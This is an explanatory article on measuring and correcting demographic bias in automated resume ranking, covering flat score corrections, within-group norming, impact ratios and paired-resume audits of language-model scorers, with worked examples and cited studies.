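# Correcting demographic bias in automated resume ranking: flat corrections and per-group score adjustments

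## From resume score to shortlist, and where a group penalty enters

Automated resume ranking software scores job applications and puts them in order so that recruiters can spend their time on the ones near the top. The ranking is biased when the software scores members of one demographic group lower than their qualifications warrant. An employer who finds such a bias can try to remove its cause, for example by deleting names before scoring, or can adjust the scores the software produces.

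Changes to the finished scores take two main forms. A *flat correction* adds a fixed number of points, set in advance, to the score of every member of the group. A *per-group score adjustment* gives each applicant a new score based on where they stand among applicants from the same group. The two methods can produce quite different shortlists from the same applications, mostly because a flat correction targets only the bias, while a per-group adjustment removes the whole difference between the groups' scores, whatever caused it.

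Software of this kind is common, though far from universal. SHRM, a US association of human-resources professionals, found in a December 2025 survey for *The State of AI in HR 2026* that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Screening and matching resumes was among the most common recruiting uses, according to an April 2026 SHRM article on the same survey. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, gathered evidence from over 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). Its key finding was that many employers who automate recruitment probably make some decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

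### How a ranker produces a shortlist

A ranker takes two texts, a resume and a job description, and returns a number. One way to get the number is to measure how alike the texts are. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector), and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the resume's vector $u$ and the job description's vector $v$:

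$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, used this method in a test pipeline they designed after interviewing several corporations that use language models in hiring. A resume's rank in the pipeline is one plus the number of resumes with a higher similarity, and the top *n* go on to the next stage.

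Other rankers learn from past hiring data which resumes fit which jobs. One is Match Score, a model from the vendor Eightfold that returns a score from 1 to 5. An employer can also ask a general-purpose language model for a rating. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on roughly 10,000 real candidate–job pairs. Its example prompt told the language model to act as a neutral evaluator, listed criteria such as relevant experience, skills and seniority, and forbade it to judge on protected attributes such as race. Eightfold's model was the most accurate and had the smallest racial disparities. All four authors work for Eightfold, which is a reason for some caution about the comparison, though not about the description of how such scoring works. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues,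 2026) had language models rate each resume from 1 to 100 against its job description.

The employer then has to turn the score into a yes or no. They can set a cutoff and pass everyone above it, or fix the number of places and fill them from the top down, as with the top *n* of Seshadri and colleagues. Anzenberg and colleagues set the cutoff at the pool's median score and counted anyone at or above it as selected. Scores from language models tend to fall on the same few round numbers, so many candidates tied at the median, and with some models well over half of the pool passed.

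A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who reach the shortlist. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For example, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports that the vendor pymetrics had overall selection rates of 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a United States rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted to rescind those guidelines in December 2026, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), but the calculation is useful regardless of its legal standing.

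### What goes into a score

A simple model of the observed score has three parts:

$$S_i = Q_i - \delta\,G_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of applicant $i$, and $Q_i$ is the qualification signal, the average score the system would give the applicant's qualifications if it detected no group. $G_i$ is 1 if the system detects that the applicant belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise. The *group penalty* $\delta$ is the number of points an applicant loses because of that detection, with qualifications held equal. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero.

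$Q_i$ is the scorer's assessment of the qualifications listed on the resume. It may predict job performance poorly, and it can be less accurate for one group than for another even if the scorer doesn't detect which group a person belongs to.

The system can infer an applicant's group, $G_i$, without being told. Tan and colleagues used resumes without names that differed only in the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed at the end. The models they tested could still classify ethnicity from those details, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 means every classification is right) between 0.925 and 0.997.

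The penalty can be negative, in which case it is an advantage. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name and asked for a yes or no on each. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, passed applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with distinctively Black names. None of the thirteen later models, released between 2024 and April 2026, showed a significant gap in that direction. Nine of them passed the Black names significantly more often, by as much as 3.01 points for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. These gaps are in percentage points of yes decisions, so they cannot be used as score points in the equation, but their direction still gives the sign of the penalty. An employer who measured a penalty on the 2023 model and kept the correction after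 switching to a newer one might well be adding points to a group the new model already favours.

Resume scores also contain noise, including *run-to-run noise*, the variation in the score when the same system scores the same resume again. For *Humanless Resources?* (2026), the campaign group Privacy International set up ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and sent the same CV to every listing. The scores varied on both platforms, and on Talenteria they varied enough to decide whether a candidate got an interview or a rejection.

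Noise in the wider sense also includes changes caused by details that should not matter. When Seshadri and colleagues swapped the name on a resume for one that signalled a different race or gender, resumes in the top five fell out of it 45.75% of the time on average. In their control experiments, typos, altered line breaks or a different name from the same group sometimes disturbed the ranking about as much, so a single resume's drop after a name swap is weak evidence of a penalty. Only the consistent shift that remains after averaging over many resumes belongs in $\delta$.

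### The penalty and the score gap

Call the group that may suffer a penalty B and the comparison group A. Suppose the system detects every member of B and mistakes nobody in A for a member of B. Averaging the equation over each group then removes the noise and leaves

$$\bar S_A-\bar S_B=(\bar Q_A-\bar Q_B)+\delta$$

The left-hand side is the *score gap*, the difference between the two groups' average scores in a real applicant pool. Anyone with the scores and the group labels can compute it. The penalty is only one of the two terms on the right, and the scores alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from each.

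The other term, the difference in average qualification signals, can arise in several ways. Applicants from one group may have more of the experience the job calls for. The groups may also differ in who chooses to apply. If members of B apply to many jobs, including long shots, while members of A apply only where they expect to succeed, B's average will be lower in nearly every pool even if the two groups are equally qualified in the working population. Some of the difference may also come from earlier opportunities, such as being able to afford an unpaid internship or having a relative in the trade. A resume doesn't show why one applicant had an internship and another didn't. Someone who thinks employers should make up for unequal opportunity can still agree that it is different from losing points because of a name.

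A gap can therefore exist without any penalty. It is easier to overlook that a penalty can also leave no gap. If B's applicants are on average 2 points better qualified than A's and the system subtracts 2 points from their scores, the group averages match and the impact ratio may well be close to 1, but every applicant in B still scores 2 points too low.

The two terms are hard to tell apart in a real applicant pool. Anzenberg and colleagues used a parser that removed names and other personal details before scoring, but selection rates still differed by group. With GPT-4o as the scorer, 76.6% of Asian candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.86. The candidates were real people with different careers, so some of the gap may reflect their qualifications, and some may be a penalty triggered by clues left in the resumes.

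Comparing scorers narrows down the cause a little. Hispanic candidates had an impact ratio of 0.94 under GPT-4o and 0.71 under Llama 4-Maverick. Both models scored the same candidates' redacted resumes, so the difference must come from the models. But this does not establish a penalty, because one model may put more weight on a kind of experience that fewer of the Hispanic candidates had, and that effect would be part of $Q$.

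Isolating $\delta$ requires removing the qualification term. A *paired-resume audit* does this by scoring the same resume with names or other details that signal different groups. Tan and colleagues made 41 versions of each of 100 resumes, with the same job-relevant content in every version of a resume. A scorer with no penalty would have given all 41 versions the same score, but the models tended to favour those with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men.

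### A running example

To compare the corrections, suppose that scores among applicants for the same job are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 70 for group A and 66 for group B. The standard deviation of these scores, called the *spread*, is 10 in both groups. The score gap is 4 points. Suppose also that a paired-resume audit shows that 2 of those points come from the group penalty. The other 2 come from the difference in qualification signals, whatever its cause.

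The employer shortlists everyone who scores above 82.8. That cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above A's mean and 1.68 above B's, so with normally distributed scores, the selection rates are 10% for A and 4.6% for B. The impact ratio is 0.46, far below the four-fifths line. The 4-point difference in averages has this large an effect, even though individuals commonly differ by 10 or 20 points, because the shortlist comes from the thin upper end of the distribution, where a small shift removes a large share of the people above the cutoff.

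Suppose that, without noise, a resume's qualifications earn 84 points from this system. If the applicant's name signals group A, the resume scores 84 and makes the shortlist, but if the name signals group B, the penalty lowers the score to 82 and the resume misses the shortlist.

### Two ways of changing the score

A flat correction of $c$ points raises the score of every member of B from $S_i$ to $S_i + c$ and leaves A's scores unchanged. The natural choice for $c$ is the penalty the audit measured, here 2 points. B's average then rises to 68, the score of the applicant in the last paragraph returns to 84, and 2 points of the score gap remain.

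A per-group score adjustment needs no audit because it is calculated from the applicant pool's own scores. The simpler version, *mean matching*, adds the observed score gap, here 4 points, to the score of every member of the lower-scoring group, which makes the group averages equal. The fuller version, *within-group norming*, replaces each score with its percentile within the applicant's own group. An applicant from B with 76 points is one standard deviation above B's mean, at the 84th percentile of B. An applicant from A needs 80 points to reach the 84th percentile of A. Both receive a normed score of 84 and rank equally, as they would if the applicant from B had received 4 extra points.

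The size of the flat correction is based on a measured penalty, while that of the per-group adjustments is based on the scores of the pool. In this example, the flat correction is 2 points and the per-group adjustments come to 4.

The methods can also differ in whether everyone in the group gets the same change. A flat correction and mean matching both give everyone the same change. Within-group norming does so only when the two distributions have the same shape and spread, as they do here. If B's standard deviation were 8 instead, an applicant from B at the group's mean of 66 would rank level with an applicant from A on 70, a gain of 4 points. An applicant from B with 82 points, two standard deviations above the mean, would rank level with one from A on 90, a gain of 8. An applicant from B with 58 points would gain only 2.

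The important change in every case is the shift in one group's scores relative to the other's. Adding 5 points to every applicant's score changes no rank, because the difference between any two scores stays the same. The shortlist would be identical if the number of places were fixed, and with a fixed cutoff the addition would have the same effect as lowering the cutoff by 5 points for everyone.

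The choice between a fixed cutoff and a fixed number of places also determines whether a correction for B causes applicants from A to lose places. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, so that 100 from A and 46 from B score above the cutoff of 82.8. If the employer adds 2 points to every score in B and keeps the same cutoff, the shortlist grows and nobody from A loses a place. If there are only 146 places, the cutoff has to rise to about 83.6. About 13 applicants from A, with scores between the old and new cutoffs, drop off the list, and 13 more from B get on. How far the cutoff rises depends on the make-up of the pool as well as the size of the correction, and it hardly moves when B supplies only a handful of the applicants.

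## Bias size compared with the spread of scores

Suppose groups A and B in the running example differ only by the 2-point penalty, and 10% of A makes the shortlist. B's impact ratio is 0.69 with a spread of 10 points, but it would be 0.92 with a spread of 40 and 0.37 with a spread of 4. An employer therefore cannot work out how many applicants will lose their places from the size of the penalty alone.

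The useful figure is the *standardised penalty*, the group penalty divided by the spread:

$$d=\frac{\delta}{\sigma}$$

In the running example, $d$ is 2/10, or 0.2. Its value doesn't depend on the scoring scale, because converting a 100-point scale to a 10-point one divides both the penalty and the spread by 10. This makes results from different scales comparable. For instance, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five current models rated resumes from 1 to 5. The difference between Black and White names was 0.047 points in favour of the Black names, or 0.04 standard deviations.

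The spread has to be measured among applicants for the same job. Pooling the scores of nurses and software engineers adds the difference between the two jobs' averages to the spread, which makes $d$ too small. Earlier screening can also narrow the spread and raise $d$. If a minimum-experience rule has already removed the weakest applicants and the remaining scores have a standard deviation of 5, the 2-point penalty has a $d$ of 0.4 among the people the ranker compares.

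### Selection rates at different cutoffs

Let A's scores be normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the cutoff be $c$. The cutoff lies $z=(c-\mu)/\sigma$ standard deviations above A's mean, so A's selection rate is $1-\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. If B is equally qualified and has the same spread, the penalty moves B's mean down to $\mu-\delta$. The same cutoff is then $(c-\mu+\delta)/\sigma=z+d$ standard deviations above B's mean, and B's selection rate is

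$$1-\Phi(z+d)$$

The impact ratio is B's selection rate divided by A's. When 10% of A is selected, the cutoff $z$ is 1.28 standard deviations above A's mean. A penalty of 0.2 standard deviations puts the cutoff 1.48 above B's mean, so 6.9% of B is selected and the impact ratio is 0.69. The table gives the impact ratio for three penalty sizes and three selection rates.

| Standardised penalty $d$ | 50% of A selected | 10% of A selected | 1% of A selected |
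|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The formula doesn't depend on why B's average is lower. Using the whole 4-point score gap instead of the penalty gives a $d$ of 0.4 and the impact ratio of 0.46 from the running example.

A penalty breaches the four-fifths rule when it pushes B's selection rate below 0.8 times A's. If half of A is selected, the limit for B is 40%, which B reaches at a $d$ of about 0.25. If 10% of A is selected, the limit is 8%, reached at a $d$ of about 0.12. If 1% is selected, a $d$ of about 0.08 is enough. With a spread of 10 points, these are penalties of 2.5, 1.2 and 0.8 points.

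Industrial psychologists did this calculation long before language models. The lecture notes *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification* outline a 1994 article by Sackett and Wilk on adjusting employment test scores. They give the same threshold of 0.25 standard deviations at a selection rate of 50%, but 0.14 at 10%. The exact normal calculation gives an impact ratio of 0.78 for a difference of 0.14, so the ratio reaches 0.8 at a slightly smaller difference. The notes also list average score gaps between groups of 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations on various tests, many times larger than a penalty of a few hundredths.

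A stricter cutoff makes the ratio worse even though it affects fewer people. With 1,000 applicants from B and a $d$ of 0.2, the penalty reduces the number of B applicants selected from 500 to 421 when half of A gets through, from 100 to 69 when 10% does, and from 10 to about 6 when 1% does. The loss shrinks from 79 people to 31 to about 4, but the number who would have been selected without the penalty shrinks faster.

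For small penalties, the impact ratio is approximately

$$1-d\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}$$

Here $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff, and the fraction divides it by the share of applicants above the cutoff. The fraction is 0.80 when half of A passes, 1.75 when 10% passes and 2.67 when 1% passes. A penalty of 0.01 standard deviations therefore reduces the number of B applicants who pass by about 0.8% at the loosest of these cutoffs and about 2.7% at the strictest.

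This growth occurs because the upper end of a normal curve thins out faster and faster. If the upper end of the real scores thinned out at a constant rate, as in an exponential distribution, the impact ratio would be the same at every cutoff in that range. Employers who select only a few percent should therefore count how many real scores lie just above their cutoff before relying on the right-hand column of the table. The ratios also change if one group's scores are more spread out than the other's.

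### Places lost in the ranking

A ranker's users often see positions rather than scores. An applicant who loses $\delta$ points falls behind everyone whose score lies in the interval they have just dropped through. If there are $N$ applicants and the density of scores at the applicant's own score $s$ is $f(s)$, then

$$\text{places lost}\approx N\,f(s)\,\delta$$

For normally distributed scores, $f(s)$ is $\varphi\big((s-\mu)/\sigma\big)/\sigma$. With 1,000 applicants, a standard deviation of 10 and a 1-point penalty, an applicant at the mean loses about 40 places, and one who is two standard deviations above the mean loses an estimated 5. The exact loss for the higher-scoring applicant is closer to 6, because scores become denser toward the mean.

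A smaller drop in rank can do more harm. Losing one point moves the applicant at the mean from about 500th to about 540th, and that applicant would not have been interviewed at either rank. The same loss moves the higher-scoring applicant from about 24th to about 30th, so if the employer interviews 25 people, that applicant no longer gets an interview.

These counts assume that the rest of the pool has no penalty. If half of the applicants belong to B, an applicant from B at the mean falls behind about 20 people from A instead of 40, because everyone in B loses the same point and keeps their order relative to one another.

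### Near-ties between equally qualified applicants

Most pairs of applicants differ in score by much more than a point or two. With a 1-point penalty on group B and a spread of 10 points, a random applicant from group A has a 53% chance of outscoring a random applicant from group B. But if the two are equally qualified, with the same qualification signal, the spread of the pool no longer matters, and only run-to-run noise can offset the penalty.

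Let $t$ be the standard deviation of that noise, and suppose the system scores the two resumes in separate runs. The difference between the scores has a mean of $\delta$ and a standard deviation of $t\sqrt2$, because both scores vary. With normal noise, the favoured applicant wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{t\sqrt2}\right)$$

If the noise is 3 points, a 1-point penalty makes the favoured applicant win 59% of the time. This rises to 76% with 1 point of noise and 92% with half a point. The same penalty therefore produces a more one-sided result in a more consistent system. With no noise, the favoured applicant wins every time, however small the penalty, provided the system reports scores finely enough to show the difference.

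Some audits report $d_z$, the average difference within pairs of matched resumes divided by the standard deviation of those differences. It is easy to confuse with the standardised penalty. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reports gender bias this way. If the penalty is constant and the remaining variation is run-to-run noise, $d_z$ equals $\delta/(t\sqrt2)$, the quantity inside the brackets above. With a penalty of 1 point, noise of 1 point and a spread of 10 points, $d_z$ is 0.71 and the standardised penalty is 0.1. Looking up 0.71 instead of 0.1 in the table of impact ratios would greatly overstate the harm.

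The formula also helps explain why models can appear fair when they rate resumes one at a time and biased when they have to choose between two. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman more often, but their ratings of individual resumes were closer to parity, according to Rozado (2026), *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. That report covers twelve kinds of favourable decision, including promotions, university places and mortgages, and found that 20 models chose the woman in 56.4% of almost 24,000 choices.

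A lopsided result in forced choices need not come from a group penalty, though, because any small influence can decide a near-tie. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nine models on resumes that differed only in a closing section on community involvement and interests. When the models scored resumes separately, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. When they had to choose between two resumes, the implied selection rate for the minority versions was 0.39 times the rate for the Anglo versions, far below the four-fifths line. Allowing ties made that disparity disappear, and seven of the nine models then called at least 94% of the pairs a tie. Chen and Xiao attribute the forced choices mainly to the order of the resumes and to a preference for resumes whose closing section was filled in. Vohra and Ravikiran, who allowed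 ties throughout, likewise found that their models tied every set of resumes that differed only in the name.

The order of presentation can hide a penalty as well as imitate one. Suppose the first resume in a pair gets a bonus of $b$ points, and the auditor runs each pair in both orders. The favoured applicant's average win rate is then

$$\frac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta+b}{t\sqrt2}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-b}{t\sqrt2}\right)\right]$$

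With a penalty of 1 point, noise of 1 point and no order bonus, the resume without the penalty wins 76% of the time, as before. Adding a bonus of 3 points for the first resume lowers this to 54%, averaged over both orders, because the first resume wins almost regardless of the name. If the noise is close to zero, the first resume always wins and the average is exactly 50%, which looks perfectly fair even though the penalty is unchanged.

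More noise can then make the penalty easier to see. In this example, raising the noise from 1 point to 3 increases the win rate from 54% to 57%. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, used the same principle to separate real preferences from tie-breaking. They asked models to choose between two options in both orders, first at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, and then many times at temperature 1. If the choice depended on the order at temperature 0 but one option won more often at temperature 1, they concluded that the model preferred that option but the order had overridden the preference. They tested resumes on three older models and found that order effects were mostly stronger than gender effects.

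### Coarse scales and tied scores

The calculations so far treat the score as continuous. If a model instead rounds scores to the nearest multiple of five, a 1-point penalty leaves about four in five resumes with the same score and lowers the rest by 5 points. The average loss is still 1 point, so a large audit will find it, but someone who tests three or four resumes may well see no difference.

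Rounding also restricts the employer's choice of cutoff. Cutoffs of 76 and 80 select the same people, and moving to 81 removes everyone who scored 80. An employer who wants the top 10% may have to choose between selecting 6% and 18%, or break a large tie by some other rule. If the same model breaks the tie by comparing the tied candidates directly, the near-tie formula applies to all of them.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) added or removed qualifications on resumes and checked whether four models' judgments moved in the right direction. They scored each resume 20 times because answers can vary even at temperature 0. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected the changes best, followed by ratings from 1 to 5 and then by pass-or-fail answers, the coarsest scale. For one software job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the original resume an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications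 lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2, but the model passed every version every time. If a 21.7-point difference in average score can leave a pass-or-fail answer unchanged, so can a penalty of 1 or 2 points. An audit based only on pass-or-fail answers could therefore miss a penalty that would matter if the employer ranked people by score.

Coarse scores cause the opposite problem when an employer shortlists only the applicants with the highest score. Tan and colleagues measured this with a *top-score rate*, the share of jobs in which a resume from a given group reached the highest score for that job, ties included. The versions of each resume were equally qualified, so every group should have reached the top score for every job. When the models gave scores without explanations, the groups reached it for only about 30% of jobs on average, and the highest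 and lowest group rates differed by about 6 percentage points. Scoring one step lower kept a resume off the shortlist, but most of those one-step differences had little to do with the group, since all the groups missed the top score so often. Chen and Xiao used the same measure and found wide margins of error, and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

### From score differences to hiring probabilities

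An employer who has individual scores can choose a cutoff and count who passes, without assuming that the scores are normally distributed. An, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. They generated about 361,000 resumes for entry-level jobs, drew the experience, education and skills at random from real resumes, and assigned names that signalled race and gender. The model scored each resume from 0 to 100.

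Compared with white men, Black men scored 0.303 points lower, white women 0.223 points higher and Black women 0.379 points higher. An and colleagues then treated everyone at or above a cutoff as hired. They used cutoffs from 60 to 85 in steps of five, because the model's most common scores were multiples of five. At each cutoff they estimated how the probability of passing depended on the name, holding the other resume details constant.

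At a cutoff of 80, about 35% of resumes passed. Compared with similar white men, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. Because the four groups were the same size, these figures imply pass rates of roughly 33.2% for Black men and 36.3% for Black women, the highest group, which gives Black men an impact ratio of about 0.91.

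The normal model gives a rough check on the conversion. A cutoff that passes 35% lies 0.39 standard deviations above the mean, where a shift of 0.01 standard deviations changes the pass rate by about 0.37 percentage points. A loss of 1.4 percentage points therefore corresponds to a penalty of about 0.04 standard deviations. For that to equal 0.303 score points, the standard deviation would have to be about 8 points. The same calculation for white women gives only about 6, because a smaller score difference changed their chances by the same amount.

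Clustered scores are a likely reason for the mismatch. Only resumes that cross from 75 to 80 affect the pass rate at that cutoff, while changes anywhere on the scale affect the average score. Converting average points to hiring probabilities can therefore be off by about a third even when both figures come from the same resumes, so it is better to count passes directly at the cutoff the employer will use.

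With a standardised penalty of 0.04, Black men pass about 4% less often than white men at this cutoff. If the scores were normally distributed and only 1% of white men passed, the shortfall would be about 10%. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), by the same researchers, applies the 80-point results to the US labour force and estimates that the effects could reach about 150,000 Black men, a total that depends as much on the cutoff as on the model's bias.

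The direction of the bias may also differ, even between tests of the same model. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women 0.45 points higher than men, and four other models from 2024 or earlier also favoured women. But in the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo passed men 1.92 percentage points more often than women.

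## Measuring the penalty with paired resumes

An employer who wants to correct for a group penalty needs to know its size and direction on their own system, because neither carries over reliably from one model or type of question to another. A paired-resume audit can measure both by averaging the score difference between matched versions of many resumes. Social scientists have tested human recruiters similarly for about fifty years, by sending matched applications to real employers and counting the replies.

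### Making the pairs

The audit starts with base resumes that carry no group signal. These should resemble the resumes the employer receives for the job, including the weak ones, since the penalty may differ between strong and weak applicants. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a process developed at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Language models write neutral resumes, then add one signal at a time, such as a sign of the applicant's age or a disability. The process includes resumes that don't fit the job, to check both whether a signal demotes qualified applicants and whether it promotes unqualified ones.

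Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model writing the second version of a resume may also change how qualified the applicant seems. The audit would then count that change as part of the penalty. Replacing only the name avoids this problem.

Names can suggest social class as well as race. Using many names for each group averages out the quirks of individual names, but it doesn't remove a class difference that runs through a group's whole list. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, five for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and put every name on each of 12 base profiles. Leaving out any single name barely changed their main results.

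Each group's names also have to appear on the same resumes. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally broke this rule in a side test of reworded instructions by putting Black names on weaker applications. One new wording seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the effect shrank to 0.01 points when they compared the same applications under both wordings.

An audit will underestimate the penalty if the system often fails to detect the signal. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues checked this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* by asking the models to state each made-up applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. If a model recognised only 80% of group B's names, and never mistook a name from group A for one from B, a 2-point penalty would show up as an average difference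 of 1.6 points. Real applicants often have less distinctive names than the ones auditors choose, so the average member of B may lose less than an audit suggests.

Auditors should compare resumes with names from two groups, rather than compare one group's resumes with a nameless one. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that one model, Gemini-fast, rated an underqualified resume lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. An auditor who had tested only Black names against the nameless resume would have mistaken this general drop for a racial penalty.

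### From score differences to a confidence interval

For each base resume $i$, the auditor subtracts the score under a B name from the score under an A name:

$$D_i=S_i^A-S_i^B=\delta_i+\text{noise}$$

The qualification signal is the same in both versions, so it cancels. The penalty $\delta_i$ can vary from one resume to another, and the average of the differences, $\bar D$, estimates the average penalty $\delta$. With $n$ resumes and a standard deviation of $s_D$ among the differences, the 95% confidence interval is

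$$\bar D\pm1.96\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose the audit in the running example used 100 resumes and found an average difference of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6 points. Dividing by the spread of 10 points gives a standardised penalty of 0.14 to 0.26. If 10% of A passes, the penalty alone gives B an impact ratio between 0.78 and 0.62.

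Suppose the auditor had instead compared 100 people from A with 100 different people from B, and again found a 2-point difference. The interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so the auditor could not tell which group the system penalizes. The interval would be this wide because the large differences in qualifications between individuals would no longer cancel.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a resume or a job advert tend to have score differences in the same direction, so treating them as independent usually makes the interval too narrow. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each of about 6,000 job adverts and calculated their intervals by resampling whole adverts. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results come from only 12 base profiles, regardless of how many requests they sent.

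An auditor can check the method by running the same calculation on two sets of names from the same group. The true difference should be close to zero, so if the interval often excludes zero, they have probably underestimated the noise or made a mistake in the design. In Yashwant and colleagues' example data, the neutral resumes produced one borderline warning.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Auditors commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of a given size. An estimate counts as statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of audits to clear that bar, the true penalty has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\delta=2.8\,s_D/\sqrt n$ and solving for $n$ gives

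$$n\approx7.85\,\frac{s_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a half-point penalty takes about 283 pairs, or 566 scores, when the paired differences have a standard deviation $s_D$ of 3. An unpaired comparison with a spread of 10 points needs about 6,280 people in each group, because its formula uses the spread instead of $s_D$ and doubles the result to account for the two separate averages. With either method, detecting a penalty half as large takes four times as many pairs or people.

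Scoring each version several times reduces the run-to-run noise, but new resumes are usually a better use of the same budget. If the penalty varies between resumes with a standard deviation of $\omega$, the run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of $t$, and the system scores each version $k$ times, then

$$s_D^2=\omega^2+\frac{2t^2}{k}$$

With $\omega=1$ and $t=2$, a single run gives the standard deviation of 3 used above. Averaging four runs lowers it to about 1.7. This reduces the number of resumes needed to detect a half-point penalty from 283 to 95, but increases the number of scores from 566 to 760. Repeated scoring therefore makes most sense when suitable resumes are scarce.

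The same formula works for yes-or-no decisions. Each pair has a difference of 1, 0 or −1, and for small gaps the variance is roughly the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers. GPT-4o-mini gave different answers in 3.8% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. At that rate, about 3,000 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 1 percentage point. An unpaired test would need about 39,000 applicants per group, because the model passed close to half of the applicants and yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the pass rate is near 50%.

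### Bias that stays the same in both versions

A paired audit measures only the effect of the signal it changes, so it can miss bias that comes from something both versions share. Suppose a ranker subtracts 3 points for a career gap, and more women than men have one. If the audit changes only the name on a resume with a gap, both versions lose the same 3 points. The audit therefore doesn't detect the penalty, even though it lowers women's average score more than men's.

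The same is true of a ranker that undervalues certain colleges or a style of writing more common in one group. These effects are part of the qualification signal. Whether they are unfair depends largely on whether the gap, the college or the wording helps predict how well someone will do the job. Testing that requires data on job performance.

An impact ratio does include such effects, but it mixes them with real differences between applicants. Gaebler and colleagues calculated both measures for 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5 read each person's resume and interview transcript and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and at a cutoff of 3 the groups passed at nearly equal rates.

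Those ratios were also imprecise. The pool had about 360 Black and 312 White applicants, and roughly a quarter of all applicants got a 5. At that sample size and pass rate, two groups with the same true pass rate could easily have a measured ratio anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.3.

For the paired audit, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and tested eight models available in April 2024. The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to the versions with women's names and to those with Black, Hispanic or Asian names. Differences in qualifications could not explain this, because every group had the same ones.

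Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications changed the impact ratios little. An audit that swaps names would find no penalty in a system that deletes names first, even if the system still inferred the applicant's group from the rest of the application.

### Two large audits of chat models

In the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a Black name and one with a White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It passed only the White name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510, divided by the 24,024 pairs, is the 2.12-point gap in favour of White names, with an interval from 1.82 to 2.43.

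Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Two of those nine gaps would no longer be significant after a strict correction for testing fourteen models. For the other four models, the intervals rule out an advantage for White names of more than about 0.3 points. Ten of the twelve later models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

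These gaps are hard to compare directly because GPT-3.5-turbo passed 91% of profiles and Llama-3.1-8B passed 42%. If each answer depends on a normally distributed score, GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap corresponds to a penalty of about 0.13 standard deviations, and Llama-3.1-8B's 3.01-point gap corresponds to about 0.08 in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias was therefore probably larger. If an employer selected only 10% of the favoured group, a penalty of 0.13 standard deviations would give an impact ratio of about 0.79.

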